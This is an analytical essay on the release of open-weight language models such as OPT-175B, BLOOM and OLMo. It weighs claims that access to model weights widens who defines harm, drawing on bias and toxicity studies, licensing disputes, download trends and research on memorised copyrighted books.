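In a 2021 blog post defending its plan, EleutherAI argued that some important work on AI safety needs access to a large trained model, and that researchers with little money should be able to do it. Studying a model's internals requires the weights, and small models are no substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI considered models of that size safe enough to release, and it wanted people to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. But it would not release a model far larger than any before it, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what that model might do.

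EleutherAI also thought that its release would do little extra damage. It blamed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 on OpenAI's paper, which had shown that a fairly simple method worked if one spent enough on it. Well-funded groups were already building their own versions. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought those actors would get the technology anyway. Both percentages were guesses. A free download helps a harasser who could never have trained a model just as much as it helps a poor researcher, so the argument works only if such harassers do little harm in total.

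The last part of the post was about false and manipulative text online. Troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already spreading it, and EleutherAI saw language models as one more tool, a "Photoshop for text". The solution to doctored photographs had not been to ban Photoshop or restrict research on image manipulation. EleutherAI compared putting a model behind a commercial API to security theatre. That was too harsh, since OpenAI later detected state-backed hackers on its service and cut them off. EleutherAI argued more convincingly that withholding models does not repair the weaknesses that propaganda exploits.

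EleutherAI used "safety" mainly to mean keeping powerful future systems from doing great damage. The post does not mention bias or argue that a public model would change who defines harm.

### Meta's argument

OPT stands for Open Pre-trained Transformers, a family of models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. Meta designed the largest to match GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, justify the release with an argument that can be set out in four steps:

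1. Outsiders have no full access to the largest models, which limits their ability to study how and why the models work and so holds back progress on bias and toxicity.
2. The research community as a whole should define risk, harm, bias and toxicity.
3. This "is only possible when models are available for study".
4. Releasing OPT will therefore, they hope, increase "the diversity of voices defining the ethical considerations of such technologies".

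Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not follow. They make access necessary for a wider debate, but not sufficient. Whether the debate widens depends on who gets the model and what they do with it. "Available for study" is also vague, because GPT-3 was available for some kinds of study in 2022. Abid and colleagues had already used the API to measure how often the model linked Muslims with violence.

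### What Meta could learn about GPT-3 from outside

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare OPT-175B with Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, but they too lacked Davinci's weights, which they had said was holding researchers back. Their results give a fair idea of how much of a hindrance this was.

"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" measured stereotypes in GPT-3 without access to its weights and compared the results with OPT-175B's. One test, CrowS-Pairs, was made by other researchers and uses pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype about a group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 means no preference. GPT-3 scored 67.2 and OPT-175B 69.5. OPT did worse in seven of the nine categories, tied on disability and did better on religion. On another test, StereoSet, OPT was slightly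 less biased, with a stereotype score of 59.9 against 60.8. The tests also gave opposite results for gender, with OPT more sexist than GPT-3 on CrowS-Pairs (65.7 against 62.6) but less sexist on StereoSet (63.6 against 66.5). Access to the weights cannot resolve this difference, because it is about how to measure sexism.

To measure toxicity, Zhang and colleagues had OPT continue 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times each. OPT produced toxic text more often than Davinci or Google's PaLM. The researchers suspected that the unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT's training data were the cause.

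Explaining GPT-3's results was harder. In one test, the models had to decide whether statements were racist or sexist. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged statements that really are hateful) with recall $R$ (the share of hateful statements that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If half the statements were hateful, a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.667. The prompt contained zero, one or several worked examples.

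| Set-up | GPT-3 (Davinci) | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| One example | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Several examples, yes or no | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Several examples, yes, no or neither | 0.672 | 0.812 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap might exist because OpenAI added safety controls to its API that were not part of the original GPT-3, or because OPT learned to recognise abuse from Reddit. OPT's training data cannot explain why GPT-3 did so much worse with several examples than with one, which is the most striking result. A filter might, because a prompt with several examples contains more hateful text, but it should also have hurt GPT-3 when "neither" was an allowed answer, and GPT-3 had its best score there. With GPT-3's weights, Meta could have run the model outside OpenAI's service and found out whether the service was responsible. This is an example of what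 Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem, and it is good evidence that closed access hinders research on harm.

Having OPT's weights and all its training data was not enough for Zhang and colleagues to confirm their suspicion about Reddit. To test it, they would have had to train a model without the Reddit text and compare it with OPT-175B. Training the original once had required 992 graphics processors.

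The OPT researchers also failed to reproduce GPT-3's published score on the reading test MultiRC when they ran the test through OpenAI's API. They thought OpenAI had probably tested the model differently. If so, OpenAI could have explained the discrepancy by publishing its full test procedure, but not by releasing the weights alone.

### Defining harm without the model

Before Meta argued that defining harm required models to study, other people had already written influential accounts of the harms of language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that models trained on huge collections of web text absorb the views of the people who dominate the web. They did not need GPT-3's weights to make this argument. Some of their evidence was about how developers had gathered the text. OpenAI, for example, had trained GPT-2 on pages linked from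 Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another collection had removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which probably excluded many pages written by and for LGBTQ people.

But Bender and colleagues also relied on other people's tests of models, including GPT-2 and Google's BERT, both of which anyone could download. Their paper shows that an author can describe harms without access to the newest model, but it would have had much less evidence to draw on if nobody outside the companies had been able to test any model.

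A second well-known account, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), sets out six areas of risk, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation and malicious use. It is weaker evidence against Meta's claim than it looks, because most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, which had its own large unreleased model, Gopher. Still, they drew on published work in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences that outsiders could also have read.

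"Only possible" is therefore too strong. People can say what would hurt them without running a model, and Bender and colleagues argue that somebody has to do so before an audit starts. An auditor must already have an idea of which social categories matter, and these differ between cultures. Most of the audits they discuss started from American understandings of categories such as race and gender. An auditor in another country would not learn what to look for from having the weights.

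A weaker version of Meta's premise holds, because studying a model can reveal harms that nobody had described. For example, Hofmann and colleagues found hidden dialect prejudice using token probabilities that a chatbot user would never see. Researchers also need some access to find out which of the harms already described a given model produces, and how often.

Zhang and colleagues want the "collective research community" to define harm, and they want civil society and policymakers to help write guidelines for responsible AI. But this leaves out many of the people insulted in a model's output, who belong to none of these groups. Weidinger and colleagues, by contrast, call for the fair inclusion of affected communities.

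### Who got OPT-175B

The release won praise, even from critics of the industry. "I applaud the transparency here," Bender told MIT Technology Review in *Meta has built a massive new language AI*. Meta published its code and a logbook of more than 100 pages on the crashes and restarts during training. Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, told IEEE Spectrum, in *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*, that such records might be more useful to researchers than the model. In the same article, EleutherAI's co-founder Connor Leahy called the logbook unprecedented, as far as he knew. But he said the release "falls short of truly open", because researchers had to request the largest model and could not use it commercially.

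Meta's launch announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), invited applications from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Meta (2022) reported in an update that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access by 26 July 2022. It had admitted 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. That is at most 15% of the requests, but the comparison is rough because several people at one university might have applied separately, and the figures cover only the first twelve weeks. Even so, 668 is far more than the few researchers OpenAI had admitted in the first months of its academic programme.

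Meta's rules for prioritising access requests did little to promote the diversity it hoped for. It gave high priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at an academic institution or industry laboratory, and described their plans in detail. Staff then checked each request by hand. These were sensible ways to keep out impostors, but they favoured people already established in the field. The launch announcement had welcomed civil society, yet a small charity with no publications and its own email domain could have met only the condition about detailed plans. OpenAI had also chosen which researchers got access, but it had at least prioritised work on fairness and representation.

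Meta's update lists eleven kinds of project that applicants had in mind, including protein design, compression algorithms, proofs in mathematical logic and ideas for quantum physics. Two touch on harm. One is the moderation of online platforms, which would use OPT as a tool, and the other is "bias analysis in survey interview research", which may well mean bias in the interviews. None of the eleven is clearly a study of harm done by language models. Meta probably picked the list to show how varied the uses were, so it is poor evidence of what most of the 668 did. Still, one might expect a company that released a model so that more people could define harm to mention some who were doing so.

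Researchers who were granted access still had to run the model. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes of memory, and Meta advertised that "only 16" of Nvidia's V100 graphics processors were enough to run it. Few universities could spare that many. In *GPT-Free*, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that he would love to use the model but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure" to run it. Sap had helped create RealToxicityPrompts, the test that Meta used to measure OPT's toxicity. If even Sap expected difficulty, a sociologist with only a laptop could not run it. The paid API to GPT-3 was more accessible to her, even though it gave her no access to the weights.

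The non-commercial licence had a clearer purpose. Zhang and colleagues considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted researchers to measure its faults before companies built products on it. They also hoped to encourage work on problems that might not interest companies. Singh doubted that the restriction had much to do with harm and suspected it was meant to make the release acceptable to the business. The restriction also meant that few members of the public would ever use OPT-175B, so researchers could study what it could write but not how it affected a large number of users.

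### Research on harm that used OPT

Later work gives Meta's argument more support than those first three months do. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced Stanford's HELM ranking, compared the toxicity of many models, open and closed. On BOLD, a set of sentence openings that seldom provoke abuse, the OPT model with 66 billion weights wrote toxic text 1.8% of the time, and no other model reached 1%. This independent result agrees with what Meta had found about the largest version. But the test needed only the models' output, so access through an API would have been enough.

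A study of prejudice against LGBTQ people made much fuller use of the weights, and it comes closest to what Meta had in mind. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*, began by asking 295 LGBTQ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. They counted as harm anything from emotional discomfort to violence and lost jobs. From the answers they took 182 statements, and combined them with names, pronouns and labels to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". For models such as OPT, which read from left to right, each sentence gets the score

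$$\text{score}(S) = 100\sum_{i}\log P\left(u_i \mid s_{<u_i}\right),$$

where the $u_i$ are the words that both sentences share and $s_{<u_i}$ is everything before the word in question. In the example, the score depends on how strongly the model expects "people are sinful" after each label. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about LGBTQ people wins, and 50 would again be neutral.

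The average over 20 models was 66.5, so the models favoured the insult to LGBTQ people in about two pairs out of three. The three OPT models in the study did better than most, scoring 57.0, 59.4 and 61.3. But the smallest OPT model scored 39.7 on statements about people called "queer" and 92.1 on statements about asexual people. Meta's own evaluation could not have found this difference, because CrowS-Pairs has a single category for sexual orientation. Asking more people what had hurt them changed what researchers measured, which is the kind of benefit Zhang and colleagues had predicted.

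The weights also let Felkner and colleagues try to reduce the bias. They trained 16 of the models further, separately on news articles about LGBTQ issues and on tweets about the same subjects, many of them by members of the community. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. The second average is close to the unbiased score of 50, but individual models trained on the tweets scored between 36.7 and 70.3. A score well below 50 means that a model is more likely to aim the same insults at straight people than at LGBTQ people, and Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out what such a score means in practice.

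Their study strongly supports releasing weights, but it gives much weaker support to the way Meta released OPT-175B, because they never used that model. The largest OPT model they tested had 6.7 billion weights, and they retrained nothing above 2 billion. They could download all of these without applying. They left out closed models, so they could not compare OPT with GPT-3, and they say that many of the models then in use were far larger than the ones they tested. OPT was also a limited stand-in for the models people used because Meta, which wanted a copy of GPT-3, had released it without any training to reduce bias or toxicity. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the public mostly used models that had received a good deal of this training, and researchers could learn little from OPT about what the training hides or fails to remove.

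The survey came first and required no model, which also matters for Meta's "only possible" claim. The respondents knew from their own lives what harmed them, and could have described it just as well if Meta had released nothing. The sample was mostly American and entirely English-speaking, with too few older, Black and Hispanic people, which a better survey could correct but access to weights could not.

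### Studying a model and having a say

Even if everyone who answered Felkner and colleagues' survey agreed about a stereotype, and the test showed that a company's model repeated it, the company could ignore them. Researchers who can study a model can publish evidence about it, and sometimes publicity is enough to make a company act. But having a say in the norms means taking part in the decision about what the model may do, or whether to release it, and downloading the weights doesn't give anyone a part in that decision.

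Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, whom Zhang and colleagues thank for advice on the release, made a similar point two weeks later. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) accept that outsiders from many backgrounds must be able to examine models, because no single organisation can foresee all the risks. But they object to each developer deciding its release policy alone, even if it chooses to be generous. They argue that democracy is a way of making decisions together under fair procedures, although people often use "democratisation" to mean giving everyone access to AI.

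Liang and colleagues proposed a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. A researcher would submit a plan of two or three pages stating what kind of access she needed. At least three reviewers, including one from the developer, would consider it, and the board would recommend whether to grant access. The developer would make the final decision, but the public would know if it went against the board. Such a board would have let outsiders advise on who received OPT-175B, which Meta decided by itself. It would have dealt with researchers' access, not the behaviour of products. Liang and colleagues also noted that a developer can host the weights on its own machines and supply the computing power, which would have helped people in Sap's position.

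Two years later, some of the same people gave a different account of how open weights spread power. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Liang and Joelle Pineau of Meta, points out that the developer of a closed model alone determines what behaviour is acceptable. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to behave differently. This argument is more convincing than the one made in 2022 because it does not depend on persuading the original developer. The retraining on tweets in the WinoQueer study is a small example. However, retraining gives people power only over their own copy, and a company that keeps using the original is unaffected.

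Kapoor and colleagues also argue that outside scrutiny, particularly by people from marginalised groups, has often revealed problems that developers missed. That is true, but several of the studies they cite examined closed products. Latanya Sweeney studied the advertisements Google showed beside searches for names, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces. None of the three had the companies' code. Kapoor and colleagues are more careful about what weights reveal, and say that releasing them does not guarantee transparency about training data, working conditions or a model's effects once people use it.

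OPT-175B's licence limited even altered copies of the model to research, so nobody could build a commercial product on one. Meta's next model, LLaMA, was also meant for researchers when Fortune (2023) reported on it that February, but Kapoor and colleagues cite its release to show that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Meta dropped the restriction to research in July 2023 with Llama 2, which it offered for "research and commercial use", as Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*. Businesses could then release their own versions of a Meta model to the public. Developers with the skill and hardware to retrain a model gained most from this change. Someone who had answered Felkner and colleagues' survey would benefit only if one of those developers used the answers.

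## BLOOM and later open models: who gained a say

While Meta was training OPT-175B, more than a thousand volunteers in a project called BigScience were preparing BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. BigScience let outsiders in before anyone had chosen the training data, whereas Meta gave them access only after training. BigScience is therefore a better test of what outsiders can change when they have more than access to the finished model.

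### How the volunteers worked

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the two public bodies behind Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a history by participants, the founders objected that companies were training large models without oversight from researchers or, more importantly, from the people the models could hurt most. They won a grant of computing time to train one in the open.

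The organisers approached universities, national libraries, grassroots groups and internet-equity campaigners while the project's aims could still change. The ten planned working groups grew to 30, on subjects from data governance to carbon emissions. The project aimed to decide by consensus, after addressing the concerns of everyone affected and everyone with relevant expertise.

Over 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could identify only 365 of them as contributors to the released work. These contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana are the only African countries on the paper's list. Meta's access programme for OPT-175B reached more countries, 49, but access to a finished model offered less influence than participation in making one.

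Only 24 people answered a survey at the end. Most of them had a background in computer science and had joined without pay. They liked the project's openness, and almost 70% said they would join a follow-up, but some complained about the dominance of English and the difficulty of getting oriented after joining late. The survey may well be too favourable, because people who had drifted away were probably less likely to answer. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that when consensus was too slow for a deadline, the founding institutions, chiefly Hugging Face, often used their own resources to solve the problem, which also limited shared control. They doubt that the project would have achieved as much without these institutions.

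The volunteers also had no say in whether to build a large model, because the founders had settled that in the grant application. The supercomputer's timetable set the deadline for the data, so the groups had to do work in parallel that should have been done in sequence. For example, they had to collect data while still agreeing on how to govern it.

### Whose values and whose languages

Few people joined the drafting of BigScience's ethical charter until there was a first draft to debate. Members adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached those who had no time for the debate but left less room for nuance. In the charter, BigScience describes a bottom-up process followed by a final revision by experts in ethics and law, and gives members who disagree with a value the right to object.

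The charter commits members to inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. It also describes BigScience's results, including the future model, as made by the research community for the research community. That purpose is narrower than the founders' concern for the people whom models hurt. Meta had also wanted the research community to define harm. BigScience brought more lawyers, philosophers and linguists into that community, but people outside it still had to join a technical project and work unpaid, mostly in English, to influence the result.

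Speakers of particular languages had the most direct influence, because they helped choose the data. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, it expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to select sources and guide the processing. The final list had 46 languages.

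Groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, helped run events where volunteers catalogued texts. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language. The filters were meant to remove spam and garbled text without judging the content, to avoid the damage done by blocklists like the one Bender and colleagues had criticised. Even so, 38% of the training text came from a general web crawl, partly because a model of this size needed so much text.

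English made up about 30% of BLOOM's training text. The Niger-Congo languages together made up about 0.4 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. The smallest of them, Chitumbuka, had 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella. The table compares the amount of training text in five languages with BLOOM's translation scores when given one example. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a human translation.

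| Language | Training text (gigabytes) | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 208 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| Hindi | 24.6 | 35.1 | 27.2 |
| Bengali | 18.6 | 29.9 | 24.6 |
| Swahili | 0.24 | 37.4 | 20.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

Choosing BLOOM's languages gave speakers real influence over what went into the model, but much less over how well it would work for them. Yoruba was among the chosen languages, but BLOOM could barely translate it. A dedicated translation model did no better, so BigScience was not unusually careless. The amount of training text does not fully explain the results either, because BLOOM translated Swahili into English slightly better than Hindi, despite having about a hundredth as much Swahili text. It also translated Galician well, though Galician was not among the chosen languages, presumably because it resembles Portuguese.

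### A licence with thirteen restrictions

BigScience also tried to control what people did with BLOOM after its release. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group first considered a non-commercial licence, as Meta had chosen for OPT-175B. The group dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define, and whether a use was commercial often affected the risk of harm less than its other features did. Instead, they allowed commercial use but wrote 13 restrictions on particular applications. They drew on the charter, participants' opinions, draft European law and the model card, which describes the model's intended uses and limitations.

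*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Muñoz Ferrandis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a charter is hard to enforce without a document such as a licence. Such licences also require anyone who shares a modified model to pass on the same restrictions. BigScience says in the preamble to BLOOM's licence that it does not aim to impose its values on users, but it is hard to see how a list of forbidden uses could avoid doing so.

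One objection to the finished licence came from an outside researcher with the username murawaki, in a thread that yjernite opened, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. He worked on linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text and might one day help people evade censorship. To prevent deception, the licence forbids users to spread generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, but that disclosure would defeat the purpose of his work. A BigScience member thanked him and promised to discuss the point with others.

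It is also unclear who could enforce such rules. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) discusses a related licence and gives the example of a company that improves a BigScience model, after which somebody uses the new version to harass a person online. The victim might be able to sue, or BigScience, or only the company. BigScience never set up a legal entity, which probably made enforcement harder.

The restrictions also conflict with a common definition of openness. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, according to Paris, Moon and Guo (2025). BigCode, a successor project to BigScience, accepts in *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that its own similar licence is not open source under the Initiative's terms. The conflict is hard to avoid, because a community that controls how its model is used limits other people's freedom to use it.

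### Access and power

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings of the phrase: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. The first three are about sharing access to the systems, the work of building them and the money they earn. The fourth is about how to balance access against society's other needs and values. The distinction helps show how differently Meta and BigScience shared power.

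| Meaning | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Researchers whom Meta approved | Anyone with the hardware, within 13 restrictions |
| Development | Meta's staff | Volunteers and founding institutions |
| Profits | No commercial use | Commercial use allowed, but no pay for most volunteers |
| Governance | Meta decided | Participants sought consensus on the charter and licence |

BigScience did better than Meta on all four, but its governance covered only its own model. Releasing a model widely can even be undemocratic. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, a forum post relaying Seger's argument, gives the example of Stability AI, which released an image generator that users could adapt to make fake pictures of real people. One company made that decision for everybody, so it is not clear that the release made governance more democratic.

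Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, describe a limit on participation that no release policy can remove, which they call the participatory ceiling. If developers intend a model for almost any purpose, they cannot say in advance whom it will affect or how, and the people affected cannot meaningfully shape it. Suresh and colleagues propose that communities take part in decisions about particular fields, such as clinical care or journalism, and about single applications, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility.

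BLOOM suggests that small groups are better suited to some decisions than to others. Three fluent speakers could sensibly choose sources in their own language, but no three people could decide which uses of a language model would be harmful in every country. The steganographer's complaint shows that even a large group can easily overlook a use.

The cost of computing also limits outsiders' power. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who argue that AI differs from ordinary software because it depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". An open licence alone therefore cannot enable outsiders to build a rival. BigScience did build one, but it needed 384 of Nvidia's A100 processors for about three and a half months, on a supercomputer funded by the French government. Other volunteer groups could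 not count on the public grant that made BigScience independent of the largest technology companies.

Defenders of open weights reply that people can gain influence without training a model from scratch. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that release lets civil society, regulators and independent researchers test a developer's claims, lets communities adapt models to languages that companies neglect, and lets more people influence how AI is governed. Some of them have an interest in the argument because they work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. But open weights do let people test and adapt models, as Felkner and colleagues showed when they retrained models on tweets about LGBTQ issues. However, Tse and colleagues also say that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because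 running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. A barrier high enough to stop most criminals would also stop most charities from using these models.

Their point about neglected languages is mainly about making models useful, and they give no example of a release that led speakers of such a language to study harm. BigScience provides some evidence that participation can lead to such research. Jernite and colleagues report that its evaluators found earlier bias tests of limited use, partly because many focused on English. They called for tests designed for particular cultures and for explicit descriptions of the forms of bias being measured. They did this before BLOOM's weights were public, so it is evidence for involving people early but not much evidence about what release adds.

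### Who makes open models now

The suppliers of open models have changed a great deal since 2022. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts total downloads of the open models it tracks at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Over that year, total downloads rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion for Chinese models and from 177 million to 723 million for American ones. European models reached only 163 million.

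Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because automated systems can download the same files repeatedly. But other measures show the same shift toward Chinese models. They were the basis for 10% of new adapted versions in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, while Europe's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

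Researchers have made a similar choice. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers scientific papers that used language models. Among the 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44% chose an open-weight family. Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of those choices, and Alibaba's Qwen alone for nearly half. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open-weight one, though often only for comparison. The paper cautions that the growth in open-weight use may not reflect a broad movement towards open science, since so much of it comes from a few Chinese families.

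The evidence for the argument about power is mixed. Open release has helped new developers gain ground on American companies, and researchers now have more models to choose from. But Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is also a very large company, and people who download Qwen have no say in how the company trains the next version.

### What published training data adds

Most of these popular models come without their training data. The Allen Institute for AI and several universities released OLMo in two sizes, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and published the weights, training text, code, training logs and hundreds of copies saved during training (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024, *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*). Apertus, which a group of Swiss universities and a national computing centre released in 2025, is another fully open model.

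This extra material can help researchers study whether Reddit data makes a model toxic, a question Meta could not answer about OPT-175B. Reddit supplied 80 billion of the roughly 2,670 billion tokens in OLMo's training collection, or 3%. A researcher can read those posts, work out when the model processed them and test its saved copies to see when toxic replies became more common. Such a pattern would only suggest that Reddit was the cause. To test this further, the researcher could use the published code to retrain a model of 1 billion weights without Reddit, which would cost far less than retraining OPT-175B would have cost Meta.

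Access to the training data also helps researchers separate learning from memorization. Before training OLMo, Groeneveld and colleagues removed documents containing passages from one collection of test texts, so that the model would not do better on those texts because it had already seen them. With an ordinary open-weight model, outsiders have to trust that the developer did this.

Publishing everything can conflict with the rights of the people who wrote the text. BigScience sought permission from some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept sources separate so that it could respect different conditions. Because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original holders, it could openly distribute only 223 of the 498 parts of its training collection. It invited researchers to apply to work on the rest. These restrictions made BLOOM harder to study than OLMo, though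 many of the people in its data might support them.

In 2024, the larger OLMo model averaged 69.3 on eight reasoning tests and the Llama 2 model of the same size averaged 70.5, so publishing its training data had not put OLMo far behind. But it had only 7 billion weights, a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3. A researcher who wants to know where a behaviour came from may therefore have to study a model much smaller than the ones most people use.

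### How well an open model can stand in for a closed one

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks, and that the gap had narrowed. OpenAI had released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2.

A lag of months can still matter because OpenAI may replace a chatbot's model several times in that period. If a harm depends on a model's abilities, such as persuading people or carrying out long tasks, tests on a weaker open model may understate it.

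An open model that matched a closed one on every benchmark might still be a poor substitute in a study of harm. Benchmarks mostly measure ability, while bias and refusals also depend on the training text, the human ratings and the developer's policies. In Hofmann and colleagues' test of criminal verdicts, for example, the open models showed prejudice in the same direction as the closed models, but less strongly.

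A result found in several unrelated open models is a better guide to closed models than a result from the strongest open model alone. It gives researchers good reason to look for the same harm in a popular chatbot, but they still have to query the chatbot to measure it there.

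## Copyrighted books memorised by models: one question asked with weights and without

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 open-weight models had memorised of 200 books. Eight months later, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether books could be extracted from four closed models. Ahmed, Cooper and Percy Liang worked on both papers, and the second mostly used books that the first had found Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost entirely.

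*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Extraction is narrower and requires a user to deliberately get the model to write out the copy. A model can therefore have memorised text that nobody manages to extract. An API shows only the model's output, so the two studies could not measure quite the same thing.

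### Measuring a book inside the weights

Cooper and colleagues took 100 tokens from a book and split them into a prefix of 50 and a suffix of 50. They wanted to know how likely the model was, given the prefix, to write exactly that suffix. They did not have to let it write anything. When a model processes a passage, it computes a probability for each token given the true tokens before it, so one run over the 100 tokens supplies all the numbers. The researchers then multiplied the last 50:

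$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr\left(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}\right),$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the passage. They assumed a common setting in which the model picks only from its 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so a suffix with a single token outside that list scores zero.

If the model gave each of the suffix's 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole suffix would have a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. At that threshold, someone who sent the prefix 1,000 times could expect to get the exact suffix back once.

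To cover a whole book, they slid this window forward 10 characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows. They overlapped the windows heavily because nobody outside the company knows how it split the book for training, and a model may complete a passage from one starting point but not from another a few words away. A character counts as covered if it lies in at least one suffix above the threshold, and a book's score is the share of its characters that are covered.

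A high probability could also mean that the text is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran the test on four books published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended. In one of them, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached even a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. These checks make it hard to argue that the method counts text as memorised when it is merely predictable.

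### What the open models had memorised

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta is known to have used for training. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the whole collection. Defendants in copyright cases often cite low averages like this to argue that memorisation is a rare fault.

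The average is badly misleading for particular books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3%. The table shows how coverage falls as the required probability rises. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta.

| Model and book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
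|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The researchers could compare the models fairly because they gave each one the same test. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 3.9% and 5.8%. The windows differ slightly because each developer divides text into tokens differently, but that could hardly produce a tenfold difference. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of the same size.

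The weights do not explain these differences. Meta trained both Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 on Books3, so a book's presence there cannot account for the jump between them. Websites often quote popular books, and the repetition may help a model memorise them, but outsiders would need the rest of Meta's training text to test this.

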